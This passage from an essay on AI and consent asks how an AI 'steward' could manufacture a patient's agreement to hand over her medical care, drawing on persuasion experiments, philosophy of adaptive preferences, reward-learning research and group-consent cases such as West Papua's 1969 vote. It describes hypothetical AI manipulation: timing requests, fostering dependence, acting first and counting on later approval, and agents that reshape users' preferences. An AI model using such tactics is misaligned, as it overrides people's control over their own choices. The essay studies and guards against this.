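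Medical choices may be harder to influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policy, their investments or their choice between two food supplements, while a comparison group read cards slanted in the same direction. The model was most effective in finance and least in health. On one measure in health, a model that the researchers had told not to deceive people did worse than the cards. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its safety training. The supplements were imaginary, and the cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from focus groups.

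None of this shows that an AI could talk someone into giving up control of her medical care. The participants were online volunteers dealing with strangers, usually for a few minutes, and little depended on their answers. Ana has more reason to resist, and she can consult other people. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay, also gives an evolutionary argument for doubting that an AI could do this. People whom strangers could easily manipulate would have done badly in the past, so brief contact with someone untrusted shouldn't easily change important behaviour.

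But Ana already knows the steward. The same essay describes an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters its user can check, so she comes to believe it about matters she can't. Ana knows the steward is right about her pharmacy's opening hours, so she may also trust it about whether she should give up her decisions, where she has no answer to check against.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. So the wait before Ana confirms probably helps a little, although these studies didn't measure what remains after two weeks.

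### Whether influence voids consent

The natural objection to limiting how the AI presents a request is that people influence one another all the time without invalidating consent. A surgeon sits down before she recommends an operation because patients listen better to someone who isn't standing over them. A man proposes marriage at a restaurant his girlfriend loves. If choosing a good moment made consent invalid, almost no consent would be valid.

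Ordinary opinion seems to support this. Demaree-Cotton (2020), in *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, describes a series of studies in which people counted consent as valid if the person was capable of deciding autonomously, even if she in fact decided irrationally or in a way that didn't reflect her own values. Demaree-Cotton thinks this weakens both doubts about the consent of people who have been nudged and the case for overriding patients because they are biased. She thinks doctors should help patients to decide well, but must respect what capable patients decide even when they decide badly.

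There are good arguments for this. Ana has the right to make foolish decisions, and a rule that discarded her yes whenever someone had influenced her would take that right away. She also wasn't necessarily manipulated just because the proposal would have horrified her a year earlier, since good arguments can change people's minds in the same way.

But these judgments mainly concern flaws in how a person decides, whereas Ana's problem is that another party chooses the conditions under which she decides in order to get a particular answer. Two women could decide equally carelessly, one because she happened to be in a hurry and the other because someone who wanted her property found out when she would be in a hurry and asked her then. It would be odd to treat the second case as just another lapse of attention. Enoch's remark about nudges also applies here, since Ana might get care that suits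 her, but not *because* she had the last word.

The law on gifts suggests a way to respect Ana's answer without rewarding the steward. In English law, if a client makes her solicitor a large gift that calls for explanation, the court can presume that he used undue influence. He then has to show that she acted freely, often by proving that she had independent advice. Her trust in him and the size of the gift are enough to shift the burden of proof, even if the court doesn't find that she lacked capacity or that he lied.

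The steward is in a similar position, because Ana trusts it and it is asking for a great deal. A nurse can rely on Ana's agreement to an injection even if the steward made her more likely to agree. That doesn't mean the steward can rely on an agreement it influenced to take over her care. The drafter can set conditions on what the steward gains without judging Ana's competence. If the steward breaks those conditions, Ana keeps authority over her care and can still agree later.

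### Banning particular techniques

The drafter should ban techniques that have no proper place in a request for consent, such as threats and invented deadlines. But a list of banned techniques won't stop selection. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had told it to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when they had given it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. The two versions influenced people about equally.

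Sabour and colleagues similarly found that adding psychological tactics to a hidden aim did not lead people to make more harmful choices. In the health task, however, the model told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the one told not to deceive. That task is the closest to Ana's case, so a ban may help her more than the other results suggest.

Bans also accomplish less than one might expect because the steward can still choose the most persuasive presentation that remains. Suppose the persuasiveness of the permitted presentations follows a bell curve and the steward predicts it perfectly. The most persuasive of 1,000 presentations will, on average, be 3.24 standard deviations above a typical one. If a ban removes half of them at random, the most persuasive of the remaining 500 will still average 3.04 standard deviations above. With only 20 left, the figure is 1.87.

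A well-designed ban would do better than this because it would remove the most persuasive presentations first. Still, the drafter can usually achieve more by making the options more alike than by reducing their number, because halving the standard deviation halves the steward's gain. Selecting among similar drafts from commercial models has a small benefit, which is consistent with this.

AI developers' own rules go beyond lists of tricks. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people "only" through "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence and giving well-reasoned arguments, and never through "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". Anthropic also forbids Claude to create false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective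 emphasis, misleading implicature" or similar methods. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec.

The constitution would rule out asking Ana on the day of a frightening result, and probably the ticked box as well. But it lists sharing evidence first among the legitimate ways to influence people, and in the experiments supplying a lot of information persuaded people most. Its ban on false impressions wouldn't apply if everything Ana came to believe were true. The passage most relevant to her problem asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views. A steward that followed this closely would hesitate to argue for its own authority at all. The drafter can't count on that, because Ana can't tell from a developer's statement of what it wants from a model how the model will behave when it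 asks her for something.

### Neutral wording and disclosure

Requiring neutral wording makes the presentations more alike. The book experiment is somewhat encouraging, since people chose sponsored books only slightly more often than chance when the chatbot described them neutrally. However, that chatbot had no instruction to persuade. A steward trying to obtain consent would look for the most persuasive description that still counted as neutral.

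No wording is perfectly neutral. "Nine in ten patients keep this authority with their steward" and "one in ten takes it back" state the same fact, and even a text that gives both has to put one first. The drafter can at least take these decisions away from the steward. A reviewer can write one text for everybody whose steward makes this request, and toss a coin to decide whether the case for or against comes first.

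Ana might understand the proposal much better than she would from a standard text if the steward, which knows her, explained it through her mother's illness or her own choir. She can still get this benefit if she reads the standard text first and then asks for whatever explanations she wants. This is safer than letting the steward choose the presentation she is most likely to understand. If a hundred presentations would teach her equally well, the steward could pick the one most likely to get a yes and truthfully report that no other would have taught her more.

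Under a disclosure rule, the steward could still try to persuade Ana as long as it told her it was doing so. In the book experiment, a warning and clear labels made only a small difference, which could easily be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise report that labelling messages as written by AI hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. People who are warned know that someone is trying to influence them, but not which of their reasons they would have found convincing without that influence.

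More specific disclosure might help. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants how it had worked and which books it had promoted, then let them reconsider whether to keep their book. In the three groups that used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout, so the labels apparently left out information they cared about.

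Before Ana confirms, the examiner could similarly show her which presentations the steward had considered, which it preferred and how it expected her to react to each. If she read "ask after the pharmacy call, when she is tired of managing this", she might well reconsider. She might also still say yes, and that would be her decision.

This only works if the steward made such predictions and kept a record of them. It may be persuasive without comparing presentations. *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that developers who train a system on customers' approval can end up with one that tells people what they want to hear, even if nobody intended that. Such a steward could truthfully say that it had no plan to influence Ana, because its persuasive habits were selected during training. A rule that covers only intended influence would miss this, so the rule should also forbid anyone to train the steward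 to obtain consent.

### Having someone else ask

The most promising limit is to stop the steward from making the request itself. The rule already gives Ana an independent examiner, who can ask the question as well as check her understanding. The steward then can't adjust what it says when she hesitates. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% or 52% more persuasive than a written message by the same model, depending on the model. The steward would lose that advantage if it could make its case to her only in a page of text.

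An examiner influences people too, and a tired or impatient one might do it badly. But her influence is less dangerous if she doesn't gain from either answer and can't predict Ana nearly so well. She will also ask many other people, so a reviewer can compare her results with those of other examiners. (Whether the resulting answers tell good proposals from bad ones needs a separate test.)

The steward could still interfere through its ordinary work. It manages Ana's appointments, so it could fill her diary until her only free afternoon was the one after a hospital visit. To prevent this, the examiner should agree on a date with Ana directly. The steward could also write a helpful briefing about Ana that steered how the examiner asked, so the examiner shouldn't accept a briefing from it.

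Ana may still want to question the steward, and it would be strange to forbid this when the steward would run her care. She should be able to do so with the examiner present. The steward's answers should be short, because holding an AI to human length and speed removed its advantage over the coached debaters. It would still be as persuasive as those debaters, who were good. Somebody who opposes the proposal should be able to reply, and the reviewer should check the steward's factual claims, because people rarely spot false ones.

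All this makes the request slower and less friendly than a chat with a familiar assistant. It would be absurd for a question about which brand of painkiller to buy, but this answer may decide who controls Ana's treatment, and she will face the request at most once a year unless she reopens the question herself.

The amended rule keeps its earlier paragraphs, except that the steward no longer makes the request or gives the first explanation itself. It adds:

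*If the steward wants this authority, it tells the examiner, who agrees on a date with Ana and asks her. The reviewer writes the request in the same words for everyone, gives the cases for and against equal length, and tosses a coin to decide which comes first. No form may suggest an answer. The steward may not brief the examiner about how to approach Ana.*

*Ana may question the steward in front of the examiner. It answers briefly and on the record, and someone who opposes the proposal may reply. It may use what it knows about her to help her understand, but not to make a yes more likely, and nobody may train it to obtain consent. Before she confirms, the examiner shows her any predictions the steward made about how to get her agreement. The steward cannot rely on a yes obtained in breach of these terms, but Ana may give a new one.*

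The examiner can keep the steward out of the conversation, but Ana may have spent years with the steward by then, and it may have helped form the preferences she bases her answer on.

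## Account for preferences formed before the request and approval given after the act

Suppose the examiner asks Ana exactly as the rule requires, and she says yes at once. Eight years earlier she would have refused. Since then, the steward has booked her with whichever doctor was free soonest, so she lost touch with the doctor who had treated her since her twenties. She stopped reading her hospital letters because the steward summarized them, and she forgot the names of her drugs because it dealt with the pharmacy. She now has to choose between the steward and managing an illness she no longer understands.

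Consent is manufactured when the party seeking it has arranged conditions to produce a yes, whatever the merits of the proposal. Rules about how to ask can't prevent this, because the AI steward has already arranged those conditions before anyone asks.

### The fox, the grapes and Mill

Ana may have said yes to the steward only because her old doctor, whom she would still prefer, is gone. Or she may have come to prefer the steward, and would turn the doctor down if he came back.

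An adaptive preference, as Enoch uses the term, is a preference formed in response to a restricted set of options. In the standard example, a fox can't reach some sweet grapes and decides that he doesn't want them anyway. If he still thinks the grapes are sweet but eats something duller, he has settled for less, and his preference hasn't adapted. It hasn't adapted either if he gives up because the climb might break his leg, since he is weighing a risk.

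The difference matters to a drafter because the two cases need different remedies. If Ana has settled for less, she will take the better option once someone restores it. But she may refuse the doctor even when he is available if her preference has adapted.

The adapted fox changed his mind because wanting the grapes had become painful, without learning anything new about them. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because somebody pays you to. Enoch thinks the change is somewhat irrational but often useful, and he doesn't think it makes the preference any less the fox's own. So the fact that Ana's preference adapted is not by itself a reason to discount it.

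John Stuart Mill considered a more serious case, Mormon polygamy, in *On Liberty* (1859). He condemned the practice but opposed suppressing it by force, because it was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it". Enoch criticizes Mill for treating the women's agreement as decisive without asking what had shaped it, though he doesn't say Mill's policy was wrong. He also considers a kinder reading, in which Mill meant that such a marriage might be a woman's best option in a society that offered her little else.

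Someone who picks the best of several bad options has not agreed to having only bad ones. If Ana prefers the steward to coping alone, her consent covers that choice but not the loss of her doctor.

### Preferences shaped by injustice

Enoch imagines a woman who grows up where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She chooses to go hungry, approves of her choice and has no conflicting desires. Some philosophers would call her autonomous because her desires are in harmony. Enoch thinks this harmony may only show how deep the oppression goes.

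Enoch looks at how a person came to have a preference, because how good or bad the preference is doesn't settle whether it is her own. A woman might go hungry out of love, in a place where nobody expected it of her, and that choice could be entirely her own even though it is bad for her. Unjust methods can also leave someone with an admirable preference that isn't hers. If an injustice towards someone shaped her preference, living by it does not give her the value of nonalienation, the good of living by her own deep commitments.

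The fox in Aesop's fable suffers no injustice when he can't reach the grapes. But if he were entitled to grapes he could easily reach, and someone took them away for their own purposes, his later loss of interest in them would not be an autonomous preference.

An injustice can lead to a preference without tainting it. Someone held captive for years in a room with a piano may come to love playing it. The kidnapping led to the love of music, but the fact that it was unjust played no part, so Enoch regards the preference as the captive's own. He admits he can't define the sort of causal connection that would taint a preference. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was graver or played a larger part in forming it.

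Consent may not have its usual force when it rests on a preference shaped by someone's wrongdoing, even if the person relying on the consent did nothing wrong. In one of Enoch's examples, somebody lies to a musician about her prospects, she comes to prefer philosophy, and she lets you take her instruments. Her permission may be defective even though you never lied to her. Drafters need to account for this because otherwise one steward could ruin Ana's alternatives, and the model that replaced it could ask her for authority, having done nothing wrong itself.

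Enoch calls his own conclusion dangerous and is cautious about acting on it. The history of a preference can remove one reason to respect a choice, but it gives no reason to override it. Outsiders will struggle to tell a woman whose preferences have adapted from one who is sensibly taking her best option, and depriving the second woman of that option would add to the wrong she already suffers. Interventions also tend to be costly and only partly successful. The woman's sovereignty is still at stake, since the decision about her marriage is hers even if injustice shaped what she wants.

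Most of these cautions are about stopping people from doing what they want, but a reviewer who denies the steward its authority takes no decision away from Ana. Still, a stranger has refused her what she asked for because of how she came to want it. It would be better to restore her alternatives and ask her again than to rule on which of her wishes are authentic.

### A steward that wrongs nobody

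Enoch's account probably covers a steward that deliberately let Ana lose touch with her doctor, because she was entitled to have it manage her appointments in her interest. Now suppose the steward acted only out of kindness, summarizing her letters because they frightened her and ringing the pharmacy because she was tired. She lost the habit of looking after herself, but the steward violated none of her rights. Without an injustice, Enoch's argument gives no reason to discount her consent.

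Enoch allows that an earlier wrong, even an earlier violation of autonomy, can explain why a later preference isn't the person's own. But the wrong can't just be that this same preference was deprived of autonomy, because the explanation would then be circular. This rules out the simplest version of the argument that making someone dependent is itself the injustice.

The drafter can therefore give Ana definite rights before the steward starts work, such as a right to regular contact with a doctor who knows her. A steward that let the contact lapse would then wrong her, even if it meant well. The reviewer could establish this without first deciding whether her later preference was autonomous.

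Giving her such rights need not punish the steward for being helpful. Suppose Ana rates life with her own doctor at 7 out of 10 and life with the steward in charge at 5. The steward can win her agreement by improving until she rates it at 8, or by letting the alternative decline to 4. She says yes either way, but in the first case she ends up at 8, and in the second she drops from 7 to 5 and may even be grateful. The drafter should leave the steward free to earn her trust by being good at its job, but forbid it to win her agreement by letting her alternatives get worse.

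The two are hard to separate in practice because, as with the loss of skill discussed earlier, good service can cause dependence. The steward can limit the harm by explaining Ana's letters to her as it goes, though this is slightly less convenient.

### Approval that the act itself produces

A steward could also act first and rely on being forgiven. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

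The steward could do this to Ana by secretly running her care for six months and then telling her. By then she sleeps better and rarely thinks about her illness, and she is glad that it took over. Does her approval make up for the missing consent?

The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) helps explain why this is difficult. It describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. In one of her examples, you get a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that no human can understand it. You can't decide by imagining how much you would enjoy it, because you don't know what it is like and your tastes would change. Paul's real-life example is having a first child.

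Before Ana gives up her medical decisions, she doesn't know what it is like to live without them, and she may be defending a habit she would be happy to lose. Afterward she knows, but the steward's act has helped make her someone who approves. Her contentment is weak evidence for the same reason the vampires' is, since they might praise their condition whether or not it was a good idea to join them.

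Someone who could judge both lives fairly would need values of her own, which brings back the difficulties with idealized selves. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience partly to discover who they would become. Ana can choose for this reason if someone asks her beforehand, but it doesn't justify a steward that has already made the discovery for her.

People can also be glad about a result and still condemn how it was achieved. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas severely burned a young man named Dax Cowart, and doctors treated him for months while he demanded that they stop. He later became a lawyer and was glad to be alive, but he always said they should have let him refuse treatment. Asking Ana on a form whether she was happy with the steward would miss this distinction.

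### A model with two states of mind

AI researchers usually represent what a person wants with a single reward function that scores each outcome. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences. Each action the AI takes may change θ along with the rest of the world. The same action can then have several scores, depending on which θ is used to score it.

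In the simplest example, Bob is either his ordinary self or a conspiracy theorist. If the AI shows him conspiracy material, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he becomes or remains his ordinary self.

| | Score if the AI does nothing | Score if it shows him conspiracy material |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out ordinary and the AI maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at the time. Over *n* steps, doing nothing earns 10*n*. Showing him the material every time earns

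−100 + 100(*n* − 1),

because only the first showing gets ordinary Bob's score. Over two steps the AI does better by leaving him alone, 20 against 0. Over three it does better by converting him, 100 against 30, and the advantage grows with every further step.

If only Bob's final opinion counts, one step is enough for converting him to score best, because a converted Bob rates his conversion 100, while an ordinary Bob rates being left alone only 10. If only his first opinion counts, the AI leaves an ordinary Bob alone. But if he was already a theorist when the AI arrived, the same objective makes the AI keep him one and convert him again if he recovers.

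Carroll and colleagues then change the story and keep the numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores the nudge at −100. Once she is energized she scores it at 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let the AI convert Bob. No formula that uses only the scores and how they change can deliver both verdicts, because the two cases are mathematically identical. (The researchers themselves aren't sure about Diana, who may be right to want some peace.)

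They compare eight ways of deciding whose scores count. Five of them bear on Ana's rule.

| Whose scores count | What the AI does to both Bob and Diana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The first self | Leaves them alone | Holds people to old preferences, including ones that somebody manipulated |
| The self at each moment, over three or more steps | Changes them | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
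| The last self | Changes them | Rewards any change that ends in approval |
| The self they would have become without the AI | Leaves them alone | Gives up on helping people to improve beyond that |
| Every self they could become, all of whom must find the AI's conduct at least as good as its inaction | Leaves them alone | Often permits nothing at all |

All eight either invite undesirable influence or are so cautious that the AI often can't act. The researchers conclude that there may be no neat definition of the best way to act when preferences change, but they note that people help one another acceptably without one.

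Another of their examples resembles the fox's case. A robot and a person cook onion soup together in a video game. She likes delivering soup and has no interest in carrying onions, but doing either task makes her like it more. Each soup takes three onions, so she would get more satisfaction if she liked carrying them. A robot that maximizes her satisfaction over time therefore blocks the plates until she gives up and carries onions. Each onion moves her taste half of the remaining distance toward caring only about onions, so after three she is seven eighths of the way there. A robot that served her original taste would also interfere, by stopping her from picking up any onions in case she came to enjoy it.

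Later work has mostly defined the problem more precisely. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers have to know why a preference changed before they can decide whether to follow the new one, since a later answer may reflect more careful thought. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. Kanwal and Tran, quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), would redefine alignment as regulating AI systems' influence on how human preferences evolve.

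*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers the most practical suggestion for a drafter, which is to hold an AI to the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of a person's preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards. A reviewer can then ask whether the steward did what a good steward should without deciding which Ana is the real one. But the arguments about Bob and Diana will come up again when people write the standards.

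### What each remedy would shut out

The drafter could set a baseline date before the steward starts work and count only the opinion Ana records then. The steward's eight years of preparation would not affect the result, but Ana at 50 would be bound by what she thought at 42, before her mother died and before she took a course in nursing. A later date would reflect more of how she has grown, but also more of the steward's influence. The old opinion is more useful as a reminder. The examiner can read it to her, ask what has changed and leave her free to say that she was wrong.

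Another remedy is to record everything the steward has done to influence Ana and discount any consent that influence helped to form. After eight years, this would rule out nearly every answer she could give, because the steward taught her even basic things, such as what blood pressure is. The same rule would discount choices shaped by schooling. A reviewer has to separate teaching from grooming. A rough test is whether the steward's influence left Ana better able to manage without the steward, as when it teaches her to read her test results instead of always reading them for her. This test wrongly counts against some kindnesses, such as reading her scans for her in the week after surgery, when she shouldn't have to study them herself.

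The steward could also meet a record-keeping duty by filing 40,000 trivial entries. The damage may come from an omission, such as never suggesting that Ana see her old doctor. It is easier to compare the options she has now with those she had when the steward arrived.

A third remedy is to ignore approval given after the act. Otherwise, the steward has every reason to act first and seek approval later. But ignoring all such approval would stop Ana from renewing the steward's authority, since after a year she would be judging an arrangement that had changed her. It would also mean disregarding a grown woman's gratitude for the piano lessons she hated as a child. A narrower rule avoids both results by letting Ana's later approval permit what the steward does next, without counting it as consent to what the steward has already done.

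The narrow ban also leaves room for people to make a tainted preference their own, a possibility Enoch considers important. He suggests that this may require understanding where the preference came from and endorsing it anyway, and that the endorsement must not come from the same injustice. Ana has a better chance of doing this if the examiner tells her how her alternatives declined, and if she has a decent alternative again when she answers.

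Restoring her alternatives will take time, and she may already be sure of her answer. Meanwhile, she can keep the steward as an adviser. If her doctor retired for reasons unrelated to the steward, the steward doesn't have to restore that option, but she should still have some workable alternative. Nobody can turn her back into the person she would have been without the steward, so the rule shouldn't require it.

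The amended rule keeps its earlier paragraphs and adds:

*From its first day, the steward must keep Ana able to manage without it. It keeps her in regular contact with a doctor who knows her, and teaches her whatever she wants to learn of the work it does for her. Before the examiner asks for her consent, the reviewer compares her alternatives with those she had at the start. If this steward or an earlier one has made them worse, someone must restore them as far as possible, and she must have three months to use them. She must in any case have a workable alternative.*

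*The examiner tells her what the reviewer found, reads her the opinion she gave at the start and asks what has changed. That opinion does not bind her. If she later approves of something the steward did without her consent, her approval covers only what it does next.*

These duties don't protect Ana from the effects of other patients' choices. If most people in her town hand their care to stewards, her doctor's practice may close, and patients who refused stewards will lose an alternative even though no steward did anything to them.

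## Ask a group

Ana can lose her doctor because her neighbours hand their own care to stewards. The steward offers to take authority over the medical care of Ana's whole town, which has 81 adults, and promises to do so only if the town consents.

A town can't consent the way Ana can, because somebody has to combine 81 answers into one, and different ways of combining them can give different results. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want powerful AI systems to follow "the will of humanity", by which they mean every person's considered preferences about the future. They concede that turning those preferences into one decision requires an aggregation rule, but they don't say which rule is right.

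### What counts as the town's yes

Requiring unanimity would preserve everyone's veto, but the group would rarely consent. Even if each adult independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, all 81 would agree only about 1.6% of the time. One person could also keep the other 80 in an arrangement they all disliked.

Under majority rule, 41 people could hand the medical care of the other 40 to the steward. Towns make many decisions this way because some things, such as a clinic's opening hours, have to be the same for everyone. But the residents don't need to make the same choice about who decides on their operations. If 41 of them want the steward, it can look after those 41 and leave the others alone. By asking for a collective decision, the steward would get 81 patients with the consent of only 41. The drafter should therefore ask whether the group needs to decide at all before asking how it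 should vote.

Some questions need a shared answer, such as whether the clinic keeps a human doctor after most of her patients have left. Representatives could study such a question for months, which most residents can't. But their agreement is weak evidence of the town's consent unless the residents chose them freely and can replace them.

The town could also ask only the people a decision affects. Konya and colleagues suggest something similar for systems that affect only part of humanity. But people in nearby villages use the clinic too, and someone has to decide whether they count as affected before anybody can vote. If the steward decided, it could predict that most of the chronically ill would agree and then declare that only they were affected.

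### People who can't be asked yet

Demski, who designed the household robot that acts only on consent, worried that an act affecting the whole future might need everyone's agreement, which nobody could collect. Ana's town has a small version of this problem, since closing its hospital ward would also affect people born there in thirty years, who can't vote now.

In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) thinks that talk of future people consenting to what we do now is confused. He discusses germ-line engineering, which changes genes that people pass on to their descendants. Future people can't agree today because they don't exist yet, and their later approval wouldn't count as consent to what we did, just as Ana's wouldn't.

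Hypothetical consent does no better, according to Gunderson, because we don't know the values of people who haven't been born. A proxy wouldn't know them either, and would end up judging those people's best interests instead. Some people might not accept even something generally useful, such as a better memory, because they have things they need to forget.

In Gunderson's view, the right not to be treated without consent applies only to those who can in some sense consent. If it also covered future people, we could do nothing that affects them, since they haven't consented. That would forbid using germ-line engineering to prevent a child from being born with Tay-Sachs, a devastating genetic disease. For those who can't consent, he would ask whether an act strengthens or weakens their ability to reason and act morally.

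Gunderson may exaggerate how little we know, since we can safely predict that future residents won't want poisoned wells. But that is a reason to protect their interests, and calling it consent adds nothing. So the steward needs agreement from the people who can answer, and it owes future residents other things, including the chance to decide for themselves. Demolishing the ward may not give them that chance, but a yearly vote on the steward's role does, because a girl who is twelve now can vote in six years.

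### The Act of Free Choice

In 1969, Indonesia obtained the recorded consent of West Papua's entire population from about a thousand people. The Netherlands had kept West Papua, the western half of New Guinea, when the rest of the Dutch East Indies became Indonesia, and Indonesia threatened to take it by force. Under American pressure, the Dutch signed the New York Agreement with Indonesia in 1962. It provided that the United Nations would run the territory briefly before Indonesia took over, and that the inhabitants would decide by the end of 1969 whether to stay with Indonesia. No Papuans took part in the negotiations, as Saltford (2000) notes in *United Nations Involvement with the Act of Self-Determination in West Irian*.

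The agreement guaranteed free speech and assembly, and made all adults eligible to take part in an act of self-determination "in accordance with international practice". But it left the arrangements to Indonesia, while the UN could only advise, assist and participate. The UN wanted to send up to fifty staff, but Indonesia objected and only sixteen served.

Their leader, the Bolivian diplomat Fernando Ortiz Sanz, proposed direct voting in some towns and collective consultation elsewhere. Indonesia refused and instead held eight regional assemblies using *musyawarah*, an Indonesian practice of discussing a question until people reach consensus. The United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général sur l'acte d'autodétermination en Irian occidental* (1969) describes how the assemblies were formed. Each had between 75 and 175 members, or about one for every 750 inhabitants. In each region, the Indonesian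 governor installed a committee of five to nine members of the existing council, whose members Indonesia had appointed. These committees organized the elections, confirmed the winners, decided how many seats each group received and wrote the assembly's rules.

The councillors received seats in the assemblies. Approved organizations were to choose some of the additional members, the councillors would select tribal chiefs, and the public would elect the rest. Indonesia allowed only legal political groups to be represented, and it had banned the existing Papuan parties in 1963. When Ortiz Sanz asked for every section of opinion to have a voice, the government replied that any opponents of Indonesia did not belong to a legal group.

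The Australian journalist Hugh Lunn watched one of the elections, in Biak. According to Saltford, Lunn saw a group of Indonesians walk into a silent crowd and pick six men. Soldiers arrested three Papuans whose placards demanded a plebiscite. A journalist asked Ortiz Sanz to intervene, but he answered that he was only there to observe. UN officials witnessed the election of 195 of the 1,022 representatives who took part.

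The assemblies met between 14 July and 2 August 1969, and the representatives had to declare their choice in public. Saltford's *The United Nations, West Papua and the Act of Free Choice* reports that several later said the authorities had isolated them from their families for weeks, threatened them and offered them bribes. Officials told some of them what to say and made them rehearse it. An Indonesian general reportedly warned that anyone who voted for independence would have his tongue torn out. All the representatives chose Indonesia.

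That month, the American ambassador estimated that "possibly 85 to 90%" of the population sympathized with the Free Papua cause. His cable is among the documents published by the National Security Archive in *Indonesia's 1969 Takeover of West Papua Not by "Free Choice"* (2004). He could not have measured this precisely, but the unanimous result would be odd even if he was badly wrong. Suppose that only 1% of Papuans had opposed Indonesia, and that 1,022 people picked at random had voted freely. The chance of no dissent would have been

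0.99^1,022 ≈ 0.000035,

or about 1 in 29,000. A defender could answer that *musyawarah* aims at consensus, so dissenters are expected to give way. But in that case a unanimous result tells us very little about what the population wanted.

Indonesia also pointed out that the territory was rugged, with poor communications, and Ortiz Sanz himself accepted that direct voting was impossible in some areas. It noted too that the agreement mentioned *musyawarah* and never used the word "plebiscite". Musgrave, in *An analysis of the 1969 Act of Free Choice in West Papua*, replies that the agreement mentioned *musyawarah* only for preliminary talks with the councils about the method, and that a separate clause gave all adults the right to take part. Ortiz Sanz thought that electing representatives could satisfy this clause. That reading seems reasonable, but it requires the public to choose the representatives.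 Saltford adds that Papuans had already voted directly under the Dutch, and did so again in Indonesia's 1971 general election.

The question was also slanted. It asked whether Papuans wished to "remain" with Indonesia. Musgrave points out that the UN had listed West Papua as a separate territory, and he thinks Papuans should have been asked whether they wanted to join. In 1956, the UN General Assembly had refused to accept a plebiscite in French Togoland because independence wasn't an option.

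The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General regarding the act of self-determination in West Irian* (1969) records 1,026 assembly members and no dissent. It includes Ortiz Sanz's reservation about free speech and his conclusion that an act of free choice had taken place "in accordance with Indonesian practice", although the agreement had required international practice.

Ortiz Sanz also reported that more than half of the 179 petitions he received favoured Indonesia. Saltford found UN records of 156 of them, and 95 of those opposed Indonesia. Even if the 23 petitions without records all supported it, most of the 179 would still have been opposed.

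The General Assembly took note of the result by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions. One delegation expressed "grave concern at the methods adopted" during the debate, according to the United Nations record. In 2001 Chakravarthi Narasimhan, the retired official who had overseen the UN's involvement, called the exercise "just a whitewash". Indonesia used a similar assembly in East Timor in 1976. History Beyond Borders quotes the Canadian embassy in Jakarta, which noticed the resemblance at the time.

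### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have sought stronger protection against this kind of treatment. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, sets a standard of free, prior and informed consent. "Free" rules out coercion and manipulation. "Prior" means that the people must have time to decide before anyone approves a project or starts work, and "informed" means that they must know how the project would affect them. The people decide as a group, and governments must seek their consent through the group's own representative institutions rather than create a convenient council.

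Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. The declaration forbids relocating indigenous peoples without their consent. For mines and other projects on their land, it requires governments to consult them "in order to obtain" consent. Some governments take this to mean that they must seek consent in good faith but may proceed without it. Many indigenous organizations answer that asking for consent means little if the government can ignore a refusal. In a 2007 case from Suriname, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a middle position, requiring consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory.

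People can also disagree about whether a group has said yes. The Indian company Adani wanted to build the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland, Australia, on land claimed by the Wangan and Jagalingou people. Australian law lets a native title group authorize an agreement about its land that binds all its members, though the law doesn't adopt the UN standard by name. At a meeting in April 2016, the group approved Adani's agreement by 294 votes to 1.

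Seven of the group's twelve official representatives supported the agreement, and the other five challenged it in court. Opponents said they had boycotted the meeting, that the company had paid for people to attend, and that many of the voters did not belong to the group. Supporters pointed to the size of the majority and the jobs and money the agreement would bring. Unless somebody paid for the meeting, members who lived far away could not have come.

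The Federal Court rejected the challenge in 2018, and an appeal failed in 2019. Meanwhile, a UN committee on racial discrimination had expressed concern that Australia had not properly obtained the people's consent. The court was applying Australian law, so it and the committee could both be right.

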